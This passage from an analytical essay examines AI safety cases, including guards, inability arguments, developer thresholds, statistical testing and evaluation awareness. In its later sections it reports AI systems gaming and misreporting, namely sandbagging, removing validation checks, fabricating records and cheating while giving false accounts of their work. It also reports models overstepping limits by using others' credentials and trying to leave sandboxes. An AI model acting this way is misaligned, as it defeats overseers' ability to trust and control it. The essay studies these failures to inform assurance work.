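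This audit is manageable, but the set of possible situations remains open. The list has no entry for a clerk merging the records of two patients with the same name, or for a shortage that forces the pharmacy to substitute tablets of twice the usual strength. Both can happen to a patient who fits a well-covered combination. New drugs and abbreviations will also appear after the audit.

Khlaaf's own table of hazards includes a skin-cancer classifier whose training data did not adequately represent some groups of patients, so it may miss cancers on darker skin. The sample template rates the hazard 2B, which means critical and probable. Declaring the use makes a gap like this easier to notice, but someone still has to find and fill it.

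The supplier of the discharge assistant cannot inspect the closed model's original training data, so it can look for gaps only in its test cases and any examples it used for further training. Emergent misalignment shows that even a full set of examples would not guarantee that the model behaves well.

The hospital can try to fill in Khlaaf's missing frequency by testing. If doctors check n drafts and find no serious error, the highest error rate p that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence satisfies

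(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 clean drafts, p is about 1 in 1,000, at the lower edge of "occasional". To show that serious errors occur in fewer than 1 in a million letters, the doctors would need about 3 million clean drafts, or 60 years of the hospital's discharges. Kalra and Paddock found the same problem with test miles. The formula also assumes that the drafts are independent and that the mix of patients doesn't change. Hospitals could pool their results, but their record systems and note-writing habits differ, so a clean result in one is weaker evidence for another.

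The remaining safeguard is the doctor who signs the letters and, unlike a robotaxi's remote assistant, sees every case. But missing information is harder to spot than a false statement, because nothing on the page draws attention to it. The hospital therefore has to justify the residual risk, as manufacturers are expected to do under the driving standards. It could do this partly by comparing the model's letters with those doctors write themselves, which also leave things out. The hospital can count how often that happens by checking its old letters against the pharmacy's records.

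## Consequence-focused assurance and its limits

An airline's booking system can stop a passenger from cancelling a stranger's ticket, whatever the passenger types to the assistant. Consequence-focused assurance extends this idea to a whole safety case. The developer names unacceptable outcomes and argues that the system prevents each one, or makes it sufficiently unlikely, for any input, so nobody has to list the inputs.

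### The argument step by step

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its invoices. The argument has four steps:

1. Name the outcomes that must not happen. One of them is that money goes to somebody the company doesn't owe.
2. Trace the routes to each outcome. The agent might misread an account number, believe a forged invoice, or follow an instruction that a fraudster hid in an email.
3. Show that something blocks each route or makes it rare enough. The company's bank could accept payments only to accounts on an approved list, and require two employees to confirm any addition.
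4. Argue that the lists of outcomes and routes are complete enough, and that the remaining risks are acceptable when added together.

The approved list handles a misread number and a hidden instruction equally well, because it checks the payment and ignores the invoice. A payment is an account, an amount and a date, so a few lines of code can decide which ones are allowed. A completeness claim covers every input, whereas this claim covers every action:

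for every action a, if a would cause a forbidden outcome, the guard stops a

The guard is a separate check on the model's actions before they take effect. If the claim holds, it doesn't matter that nobody can list all the inputs, or that the model may generalize badly to unfamiliar ones. But every action has to go through the guard, and the guard has to recognize forbidden ones. An agent that also holds a company credit card can make payments that are never checked against the approved list, and a supplier on the list can still inflate a bill.

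Consequence-focused assurance suits payments because most routes to a loss end in the same small payment form. A chat assistant, by contrast, can output any text, and the harm happens later, when somebody acts on it.

### Roots in safety engineering

Engineers in dangerous industries have long used hazard analysis, in which they start from a loss, such as a toxic release, and ask which combinations of faults and mistakes could produce it. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues.

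They then choose measures, which occupational-safety specialists rank in a hierarchy of controls. The best measure is to remove the hazard, followed by replacing it with something less dangerous, building physical barriers, writing rules and training people, and handing out protective equipment. Measures near the top depend less on anyone behaving well. For the invoice agent, the top measure would be to give it no access to payments and let it only prepare drafts. An instruction in its prompt to pay only genuine invoices is a rule, so it belongs near the bottom.

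OpenAI moved up this hierarchy after agents running one of its cyber tests broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the responsible approach for now is to train frontier models with no live internet access. OpenAI puts the models in sandboxes with few privileges, runs the sandboxes on virtual machines, and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

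Chemical plants use layers of protection, including a control system, an alarm and a relief valve. Engineers estimate how often a dangerous event such as a reactor overheating begins, and multiply that by each layer's probability of failing to stop it. The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently.

### Simple guards around an untrusted model

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, apply this tradition to AI. In the dependability perspective they describe, strong assurance requires near-complete understanding of how a system works and what its hazards are. Nobody understands a learned component that well, because its workings are opaque and tests reach only a fraction of the possible cases. So they place as little trust as possible in the learned component and rely instead on a guard that engineers can build and verify by traditional methods.

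Their example is automatic emergency braking, which the United States will require on new passenger cars and light trucks by September 2029. It needs little more than a simple sensor, such as radar, and equations for how a car slows down. Engineers can give strong assurance for it within what Bloomfield and Rushby call a micro-ODD, a very small ODD such as forward collisions on highways at under 80 miles per hour.

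Crude guards can also cause accidents. A self-driving car might correctly classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it, but its emergency system might then detect an obstruction and brake hard enough to cause a rear-end collision. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest an intermediate system that notices an unclassified object earlier and changes lanes as a precaution. This system uses machine learning, so nobody can assure it as strongly as the emergency brake, but it only has to reduce how often the car needs that brake.

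Bloomfield and Rushby give a longer version of their argument in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), where they say such architectures can provide strong assurance for a whole system with only weak assumptions about its AI parts. A guard that uses AI can have its own simpler guard, and so on down to one that engineers can fully verify.

This approach suits some language model outputs very well. If a model writes a program, a separate verifier may be able to prove that the program meets its specification, or find a counterexample so that the model can try again. The result is valid however the model arrived at the program. The remaining weakness is the specification, which people have to get right. Other outputs, such as discharge summaries, have no such verifier.

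For general-purpose models, Bloomfield and Rushby concede that developers cannot anticipate specific hazards without knowing where people will use the model. They offer only weak guards for very general properties, such as ethics, law and reputation. They also claim that language models have no model of the world and are therefore "completely unpredictable". This was an overstatement in 2024, and it is even harder to defend now that GPT-6 Astra can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. But the case for guards doesn't depend on this claim, because a component that is right 99.9 percent of the time still needs a guard if one of its errors could kill somebody.

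### Arguing that the model cannot do it

A developer with no narrow point to guard can make an inability argument, which holds that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm. This argument covers all inputs at once, because if a model cannot help anyone attack a power grid, no prompt will make it do so. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability argument for a model widely deployed for open-ended use. It divides the claim of acceptable risk into capability "red lines" and offers evidence that the model has crossed none of them, but does not claim that such a case would be sufficient.

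Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out the details for cyberattacks. Their argument runs as follows:

- The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They break it into risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, the model helps a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
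- For each risk model, the developer chooses proxy tasks, which are exercises that resemble the real attack and are easy to grade. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for instance, the solver has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string.
- The developer sets a threshold by measuring how people at different skill levels perform. The model must not raise a non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice".
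- The developer tests the model, and argues that the tests were adequate and brought out its full ability.

Developers need to test only the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a model that cannot support a simple attack is unlikely to support a sophisticated one. This saves work, but it assumes that attacks hard for people are also hard for the model.

Goemans and colleagues attach defeaters to the argument, meaning specific reasons for doubt that would undermine a claim if true. A developer under commercial pressure may choose tasks its model performs badly on. Some attack methods are state secrets, so the list of risk models may have gaps. A government may have better training examples than the testers and could use them to draw out more of the model's capabilities.

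Testers can try only a finite number of prompts, tools and training runs, so the claim that no prompt makes the model dangerous also has the problem of finite samples. For example, GPT-5.4 failed nearly all the Brainfuck problems when it had to answer immediately but solved nearly all of them as an agent. A tester who tried only the first setup would have wrongly reported that the model lacked the ability.

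A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that the models available at the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. A safety case can therefore no longer dismiss sandbagging by arguing that models are incapable of it, though this result is not evidence that Astra sandbags without being instructed to.

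Goemans and colleagues divide all cyberattacks into conventional ones and novel ones that resemble no known attack, so their list is complete by definition. But nobody can write tests for the novel ones, so this part of the safety case relies on the developer noticing an attack after release, revising the case and, if necessary, taking the model offline. They point out that harm may come faster than the response, that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product, and that nobody can recall an open model. The division is useful because it openly acknowledges unforeseen attacks, but it doesn't rule any of them out.

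### How an inability argument expires

A developer relies on its model being unable to cause serious harm only until the model reaches a capability threshold, and then has to add safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI testing organization METR, found such thresholds in the policies of nine developers as of August 2025.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without human guidance, it can either find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected real systems and build working exploits for them, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack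 on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

The argument for inability in cybersecurity went from doubtful to false within seven months:

| 2026 | OpenAI's conclusion |
|---|---|
| February | Treats a released model as High in cybersecurity for the first time |
| August 7 | Cannot rule out that Astra, then unreleased, is Critical |
| September 1 | Astra is Critical |
| Late October | GPT-6.1 Terra, a much cheaper model, is Critical |
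| November | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are both Critical |

The August entry comes from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The September designation followed tests described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also watched it build an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a file.

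Tests like these can establish ability, but once a model gets a perfect score, the developer needs harder ones to argue inability, and some remain. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that no model managed to attack a fully protected target in tests by the security company Irregular, whose 15 hardest challenges stayed unsolved. OpenAI could still argue inability for such targets, but that argument would be much narrower. Meanwhile, on OpenAI's set of recent browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its own choosing in 53.5 percent of attempts, up from 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

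The ability also became cheap. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Terra costs $1 per million input tokens, half the price of the model it replaced. The claim that only a few customers can afford a dangerous model would have stopped being true after about two months.

An inability argument that is sound when written can therefore be false by the next release. This is less of a problem if the developer keeps testing and has the next argument ready, but in this case OpenAI was still working on it. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept a large run on hold until August 28. It also announced in August that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI then judged its own safeguards sufficient and released Astra on September 3.

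Later that month, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. By November it listed them among its new processes. The same month, GPT-6.2 Astra became its first public release to reach High for AI self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI systems, so another inability argument no longer held.

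The obvious next step is an argument from control, which claims that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model itself worked against them.

### Anthropic's thresholds and promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one (CB-1) if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon of a known kind that could cause catastrophic damage. The upper one (CB-2) concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if it could replace one of the few specialists, perhaps some hundreds worldwide, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

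Anthropic already applies the protections it planned for the lower threshold, including classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. For the upper threshold, it still argues that its models aren't capable enough to cross it. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed this threshold, though it said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That judgment depends on the difference between helping a team of experts and replacing one of its members, which is hard to test. Anthropic had revised the threshold's wording two weeks before publishing the card, to track the threat more closely.

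A developer's promises about what it will do at a threshold matter as much as the threshold. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped to devise such policies in 2023, explains that they were supposed to create urgency. If a company has said that it isn't safe to train a model with a certain ability until particular safeguards exist, it has a strong reason to build those safeguards. Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels.

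Anthropic dropped that unconditional commitment in February 2026. Under its current policy, the company will, on its own, keep up its existing protections, publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and maintain a roadmap of safety goals that are explicitly "not hard commitments". For the whole industry, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that people who use or steal their models will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

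Anthropic promises to delay its own work in only two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The first is when it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. In other situations, it would "strongly consider" a pause. It reasons that if one careful company stops alone, the least careful companies will determine how fast AI development proceeds.

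The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises on which people had based important decisions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organization GovAI, is more favorable. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments the company would not follow. It also warns that the reports still rely largely on the company's own account, and that competitors may use the change as an excuse to weaken their policies.

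Both have a point, but the loss is serious for a safety case. An inability argument that will expire is safe to rely on only if its expiry triggers a definite response. Under the current policy, whether Anthropic waits for the replacement argument can depend on a competitor's behavior, which is not evidence that the model is safe. The policy has improved in another respect. In 2024, Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance, partly because predefined tests might miss emerging risks. It now asks for an argument about the risk itself, which can cover hazards that no test anticipated.

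### When layers fail together

Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer has to argue from safeguards. The arithmetic of chemical plants then applies to AI misuse. Suppose people make 100 serious attempts a year to get a model's help with an attack, and have to get past the model's own refusals, a classifier, and staff who review suspicious accounts. If each layer fails 10 percent of the time and the failures are independent, the expected number of successes is

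100 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 a year

or one every ten years. Now suppose that in 5 percent of attempts some shared cause defeats all three layers:

100 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1³) ≈ 5 a year

The second figure is about 50 times the first. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would reduce the first figure to 0.01 and leave the second at about 5. Even a shared cause that occurs in 1 of 1,000 attempts would double the first figure.

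Testing each layer separately would not reveal the problem. If half of each layer's failures came from the shared cause, each would still fail 10 percent of the time, and the total would still be about 5.

A single cause could defeat several layers. An attacker might write in a code that the model can process but that appeared in neither its safety training nor the classifier's. If the staff review only accounts that the classifier flags, they will miss whatever it misses. Someone who steals the model and runs it on private computers bypasses both the classifier and the staff, and can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Anthropic's policy therefore calls for an argument about theft as well as use.

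A new version of the model can also weaken several defenses at once. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to bypass their rules in early tests, and more often left out obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI adjusted the refusals and said it was investigating the omissions. Developers check for such changes before release, but a safety case that reuses a layer's failure rate from the previous model would not account for them.

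Bloomfield and Rushby say there is little doubt that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable than systems with a single component, but it is hard to demonstrate the benefit in a particular case and estimate its size. One remedy is to attack all the layers together. If a shared cause defeats them in 5 percent of realistic attempts, 59 independent attempts have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one success. As with the hospital's drafts, showing that successes are very rare takes thousands of failed attempts in a row, and attackers may try things that the testers did not.

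Another remedy is to choose layers that have little in common. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, groups safeguards into limits on capability, training in conduct, detection and intervention, access control, and measures in the wider ecosystem. The last group is the most likely to fail for different reasons from the others. For example, a company that sells synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences regardless of which prompt or model helped the customer. But the AI developer doesn't run that check and can't vouch for it.

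### A guard can be wrong about the world

A guard compares a proposed action with a representation of the world, which can be wrong. In a self-driving car, a checker that simulates each maneuver before allowing it uses the same map of surrounding objects as the planner. If the perception system missed a cyclist, the checker will approve a path through the cyclist. Emergency braking avoids this by using its own sensor, but it has very little information about the surroundings.

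The approved list in the invoice example is also a representation of the world. It records whom the company should pay, and it becomes wrong when a supplier closes its account and a fraudster persuades two employees to enter a new one, even though the code still does what its programmers intended. Bloomfield and Rushby note that in many of the worst failures of complex systems, the components likewise meet their requirements but interact in ways nobody anticipated, or the requirements are faulty.

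Choosing a guard for text is harder. Engineers can fully verify a simple filter, such as a list of forbidden words, but it can't distinguish a chemistry teacher's question from a poisoner's. A classifier sometimes can, but nobody can show that its training data is complete, so the open-world argument applies to it too. The argument is weaker for the classifier than for a chatbot, because the classifier has one task and its developer can describe the forbidden content, while nobody can describe everything a chatbot should do. Still, the developer can't prove the classifier correct, as it could the simple filter, and has to test it instead.

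Guards also block legitimate work. OpenAI warned that its checks on Astra might pause harmless tasks, including some unrelated to security. Infobae reports that OpenAI tightened the default restrictions for GPT-6.2 and acknowledged that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Such restrictions also hinder defenders looking for flaws to repair, so a stricter guard may prevent some attacks but allow others.

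### Harms that accumulate

A guard cannot prevent some harms because no single conversation contains an action to block. Suppose an assistant is slightly too reassuring about medical symptoms, but each answer is defensible enough that a doctor reviewing it alone would let it pass. If 100 million people use the assistant and 1 in 100,000 delays treatment for a serious illness as a result, 1,000 people are harmed.

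Bloomfield and Rushby worry about a slower kind of harm. They expect AI to displace better human services, such as well-researched journalism, because it is good enough and cheap enough. They also expect it to weaken people's ability to tell truth from error by repeating mistakes and mediocrity. The only mitigation they can suggest is vigilance by developers, whether voluntary or required by regulation.

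The accumulation is easier to handle when one person causes it. An attacker can divide a forbidden project into harmless-looking questions and spread them over a week. OpenAI says that Astra's safeguards are better at using context from several conversations, and that it has expanded its monitoring of high-risk users. This helps against an attacker who keeps one account, but if the attacker uses ten accounts or several companies' models, no one has a complete record of the questions.

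For harms spread over a population, the developer could replace the guard with a measurement. It could compare how soon users and non-users see a doctor about the same symptoms, and change the model if users wait longer. This is closer to public health than to engineering, and it finds the harm only after it has begun. That may be acceptable if people can notice and reverse the harm. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly recommend resilience, meaning recovery after failure, for new technologies where some learning by doing is acceptable, but not where a failure would be irreversible.

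### An incomplete list of outcomes

Consequence-focused assurance replaces a list of inputs with a list of outcomes, which can also have gaps. Bloomfield and Rushby cite Jatho and colleagues, who applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a form of hazard analysis that includes the people and institutions around a machine, to two existing systems. One monitored drug prescriptions and the other recognized faces for criminal justice. In both, they found hazards that nobody had recognized before, and people were already relying on the incomplete lists.

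Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about which outcomes belong on the list. Anthropic's four thresholds cover known and novel chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None covers cyberattacks, the one field in which OpenAI has declared a model Critical. Anthropic says its policy covers only the most severe risks and that it deals with others elsewhere, so the omission may be deliberate. Even so, the difference shows that a list of outcomes depends on a judgment about which harms are severe enough to include.

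Defenders of the method can answer that severe outcomes are far fewer than inputs and much easier to name. People have long thought about mass poisoning, blackouts and stolen savings, and new technology more often brings new ways of causing such harms than new kinds of harm. This answer is largely right, and it is the best reason to prefer a list of outcomes to a list of inputs.

However, a list of outcomes can be short only if its entries are broad. "Many people die" covers almost everything that matters, but it leaves the engineer to find an endless number of routes to that outcome. An engineer can trace the routes to "the agent pays an account that isn't on the list" in an afternoon, but a company would need thousands of such entries to cover everything an agent might do. Describing outcomes more narrowly therefore moves the open-world problem from the routes to the list of outcomes. The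 problem goes away only where many routes pass through a single point that a guard can watch.

Goemans and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own template. They left several completeness claims as assumptions without evidence, and they call uncertainty about whether a developer has identified all the relevant risks "perhaps the core challenge" for such safety cases. They expect developers to rely on outside reviewers for the claim that the list of major risks is adequate. Outside review is more practical here than for training data, because a reviewer can read a list of twenty outcomes in a few minutes and ask why something is missing, which is impossible with ten trillion tokens of text.

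## Behavioral assurance and its limits

In behavioral assurance, a developer observes how a model acts in tests, in simulated use and after release, and infers how often it will do something harmful. This applies the idea behind election polling. A polling company can estimate a result without knowing why people vote as they do, because it can question a random sample and calculate how far off the sample is likely to be.

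Testing on a random sample of real use addresses the openness premise better than a list could, because the sample contains rare conditions about as often as they occur, including those no engineer has thought of. Nobody has to describe these conditions in advance, as long as somebody can recognize a harmful response. The developer does have to assume that the test cases come from the same mix as real use, and that the model behaves the same way in a test as outside one.

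### The rule of three

After n independent trials with no failures, the highest failure rate p that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is about 3 / n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the hospital's 3,000 clean drafts were an example. The rule follows from the equation used there, (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p is about 3.

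This is an upper bound, so the true rate may be much lower, or zero. If one of the n trials fails, the bound rises to about 4.7 / n.

A million trials without a failure would bound the failure rate at 3 in a million. Whether that is good enough depends on how many people use the model. ChatGPT's users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. That is still OpenAI's latest official figure, according to Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, but it is probably too low by now. Weekly users have grown from about 700 million to 1.2 billion, according to Kantrowitz in *OpenAI*, an interview with a ChatGPT product lead. If each user sends as many messages as before, the total is now about 4.3 billion a day.

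| Messages a day | Failures a day that a million clean trials cannot rule out | Clean trials needed to bring the bound below one failure a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion (latest official figure) | 7,500 | 7.5 billion |
| 4.3 billion (scaled up by number of users) | 12,900 | 12.9 billion |

Thousands of failures a day may be tolerable if each is a wrong opening time for a museum, but not if each could kill somebody. For failures that dangerous, the developer would need billions of trials.

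Running the trials is easier than grading the answers. ChatGPT handles 7.5 billion messages in three days, but a person who spent one minute grading each answer would need about 14,000 years without a break, so the grader has to be a program, probably another model. If it misses a random 10 percent of failures, the bound on the failure rate only rises from 3 / n to 3.3 / n. But if it never detects a certain kind of failure, no number of trials can bound the rate of that kind. A grader that wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would also send 750,000 harmless answers to human reviewers.

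### Flight software and test miles

Engineers of flight software ran into this limit decades ago. In 1993, Butler and Finelli argued that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software, and Littlewood and Strigini separately reached much the same conclusion that year. A common target for such software is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testers would need 3 billion failure-free hours to show this, which is about 340,000 years on one computer, or 34 years on 10,000 computers.

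Both papers also considered reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix faults. These models still required enormous amounts of testing. Bloomfield and Rushby take the same position on AI today. They welcome work that makes AI systems more reliable, but say it doesn't amount to assurance unless it justifies a claim that failures stay below some bound.

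Kalra and Paddock use similar arithmetic to estimate how many test miles are needed. American roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a manufacturer would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that its cars are no worse than that. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes their conclusion that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". Kalra and Paddock wanted regulations that adapt as evidence accumulates, since some uncertainty will remain.

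A language model's developer can collect trials much faster than a car company can collect miles, because a chat takes seconds and thousands can run at once. But a car company can count failures more easily. Everybody agrees when a car has killed someone, whereas two doctors may disagree about whether an answer on chest pain was dangerously reassuring.

### Forecasting from the worst samples

The rule of three uses only whether each trial passed or failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same queries by measuring each one's elicitation probability, the probability that it causes a failure. A model that refuses a request the first time may still grant it once in a thousand repetitions. The paper finds that the largest elicitation probabilities grow predictably as the number of queries increases.

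The method has four steps:

1. Take a sample of m queries and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to find the score that only 1 query in n would reach, and convert it back into a probability.

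If the line is straight, and the worst query succeeds 1 time in 10^k, then k shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries succeeds 1 time in a million and the worst of 1,000 succeeds 1 time in 1,000. Then k has halved from 6 to 3, so for the worst of 10,000 queries it should be 1.5, a success rate of about 3 percent. The worst of 100,000 should succeed about 18 percent of the time. A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would probably have seen none succeed.

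Jones and colleagues tested this on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 queries about each, and they compared forecasts from small samples with the actual worst cases among up to 90,000 other queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all settings for forecasting the worst query, 72 percent of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the worst query 34 percent of the time, while a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores did so 72 percent of the time.

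Most of these forecasts concern the probability of one particular sentence, which takes little computation to calculate. A smaller experiment with 10,000 queries sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

This improves on counting failures, and a developer could use it to decide which weaknesses to fix before release. It is less suitable as a bound in a safety case, because its estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten and are too low a third of the time. The method has also been tested only up to three orders of magnitude beyond the sample, while ChatGPT's official daily traffic is nearly 28,000 times the largest set of queries in the worst-case tests. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue, but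 checking this on billions of queries would be too expensive.

The line can also only describe failures that leave some trace in the sample. For example, the model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on insecure code rarely gave misaligned answers unless a question asked for a Python string. If no question in the sample asked for one, a line could still be fitted through the ten highest scores, but it would not reflect the effect of the Python cue. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and they leave out attackers who adapt to the model.

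### Audits that look for failures

Developers also use AI agents to look for failures. An auditing agent might invent a company, play an impatient manager, and see whether the model deletes a safety check to meet a deadline. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives such agents a lot of computing power. The agents caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing validation checks that were in the way, trying to leave a sandbox to recover lost data, and fabricating records without telling the user.

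An audit can follow a long conversation or a multi-step task. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic published a paper in November 2026 warning that single prompts and refusal rates may not show how models behave in real situations. A model might refuse at first but comply after the user gradually changes the context.

One failure in an audit proves that the model can fail in that way, and the developer can then try to fix it. But an audit doesn't measure how often the failure will happen in use. If an auditor finds misconduct in 5 percent of its scenarios, the rate in ordinary use could be far lower, because the auditor picked scenarios likely to elicit misconduct. An audit that finds no misconduct is also hard to interpret, since the auditor may have tested the wrong scenarios. The rule of three doesn't apply to either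 result, because the scenarios are not a random sample of use.

Auditors also tend to look for failures that somebody has already seen. The UK AI Security Institute considers information from earlier incidents a valuable guide for tests, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). It also says that a full assessment would have to find kinds of failure that earlier models never showed, and calls this an urgent and open problem. The open-world problem therefore also affects the people who write test scenarios.

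### Models that recognize a test

Using test results to predict how a language model will behave in use assumes that it behaves the same way in both settings. That assumption may fail if the model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model in each company's family did best. Because the models were asked to make this distinction, the results don't show how often they think about it unprompted.

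Other studies measure how often a model mentions the test in its reasoning. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that the rate rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during training. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. These rates come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend. They are also lower bounds on how often models recognize tests, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

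Anthropic now also examines the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored whether awareness of the test had influenced a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold for such influence in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card barely indicates whether the awareness made the model's behavior look better or worse, or by how much, which is the information a safety case needs.

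Suppose the worst case, in which a model always behaves well when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes a share a of the n trials, only the other (1 − a) × n clean trials are evidence about use, and the bound becomes

p ≈ 3 / ((1 − a) × n)

At a = 0.43 this is about 5.3 / n, a modest loss. At a = 0.837, the highest rate at which one of OpenAI's models voiced awareness in a recent safety test, it is about 18 / n. A million clean trials would then be consistent with up to 46,000 failures a day at ChatGPT's official volume, instead of 7,500.

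Even this calculation is too generous if the model recognizes some kinds of test more easily than others. Tests of severe misconduct are probably the easiest to recognize, because real users rarely leave an unguarded password next to a note about shutting the model down. If a model recognized every test of credential theft, the developer would have no usable trials of that behavior, however many it had of other behaviors.

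### Which way the error runs

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that tested whether six OpenAI models respect warnings and compared the results with similar situations in anonymized logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models voiced awareness of a test in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases but only 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones. Yet all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

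The models' guesses about what the test measured seem to explain much of this. Models that correctly inferred they should respect the warnings did so 61.3 percent of the time. Others thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions and treated the warnings with suspicion, succeeding in only 22.8 percent of attempts. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately, and that six models is a small sample.

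Newer models may also behave better when told that their behavior is being measured, as safety researchers fear. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a statement that the environment measured agents' behavior. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same statement lowered the rate from 57 to 53 percent. The result comes from one environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

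peralice also nearly missed some of the cheating. When the automatic grader flagged certain runs, Fable 5.2's own account of its solutions was so convincing that the flags looked like bugs in the grader. On closer inspection, the numbers in its account were different from the ones in its code.

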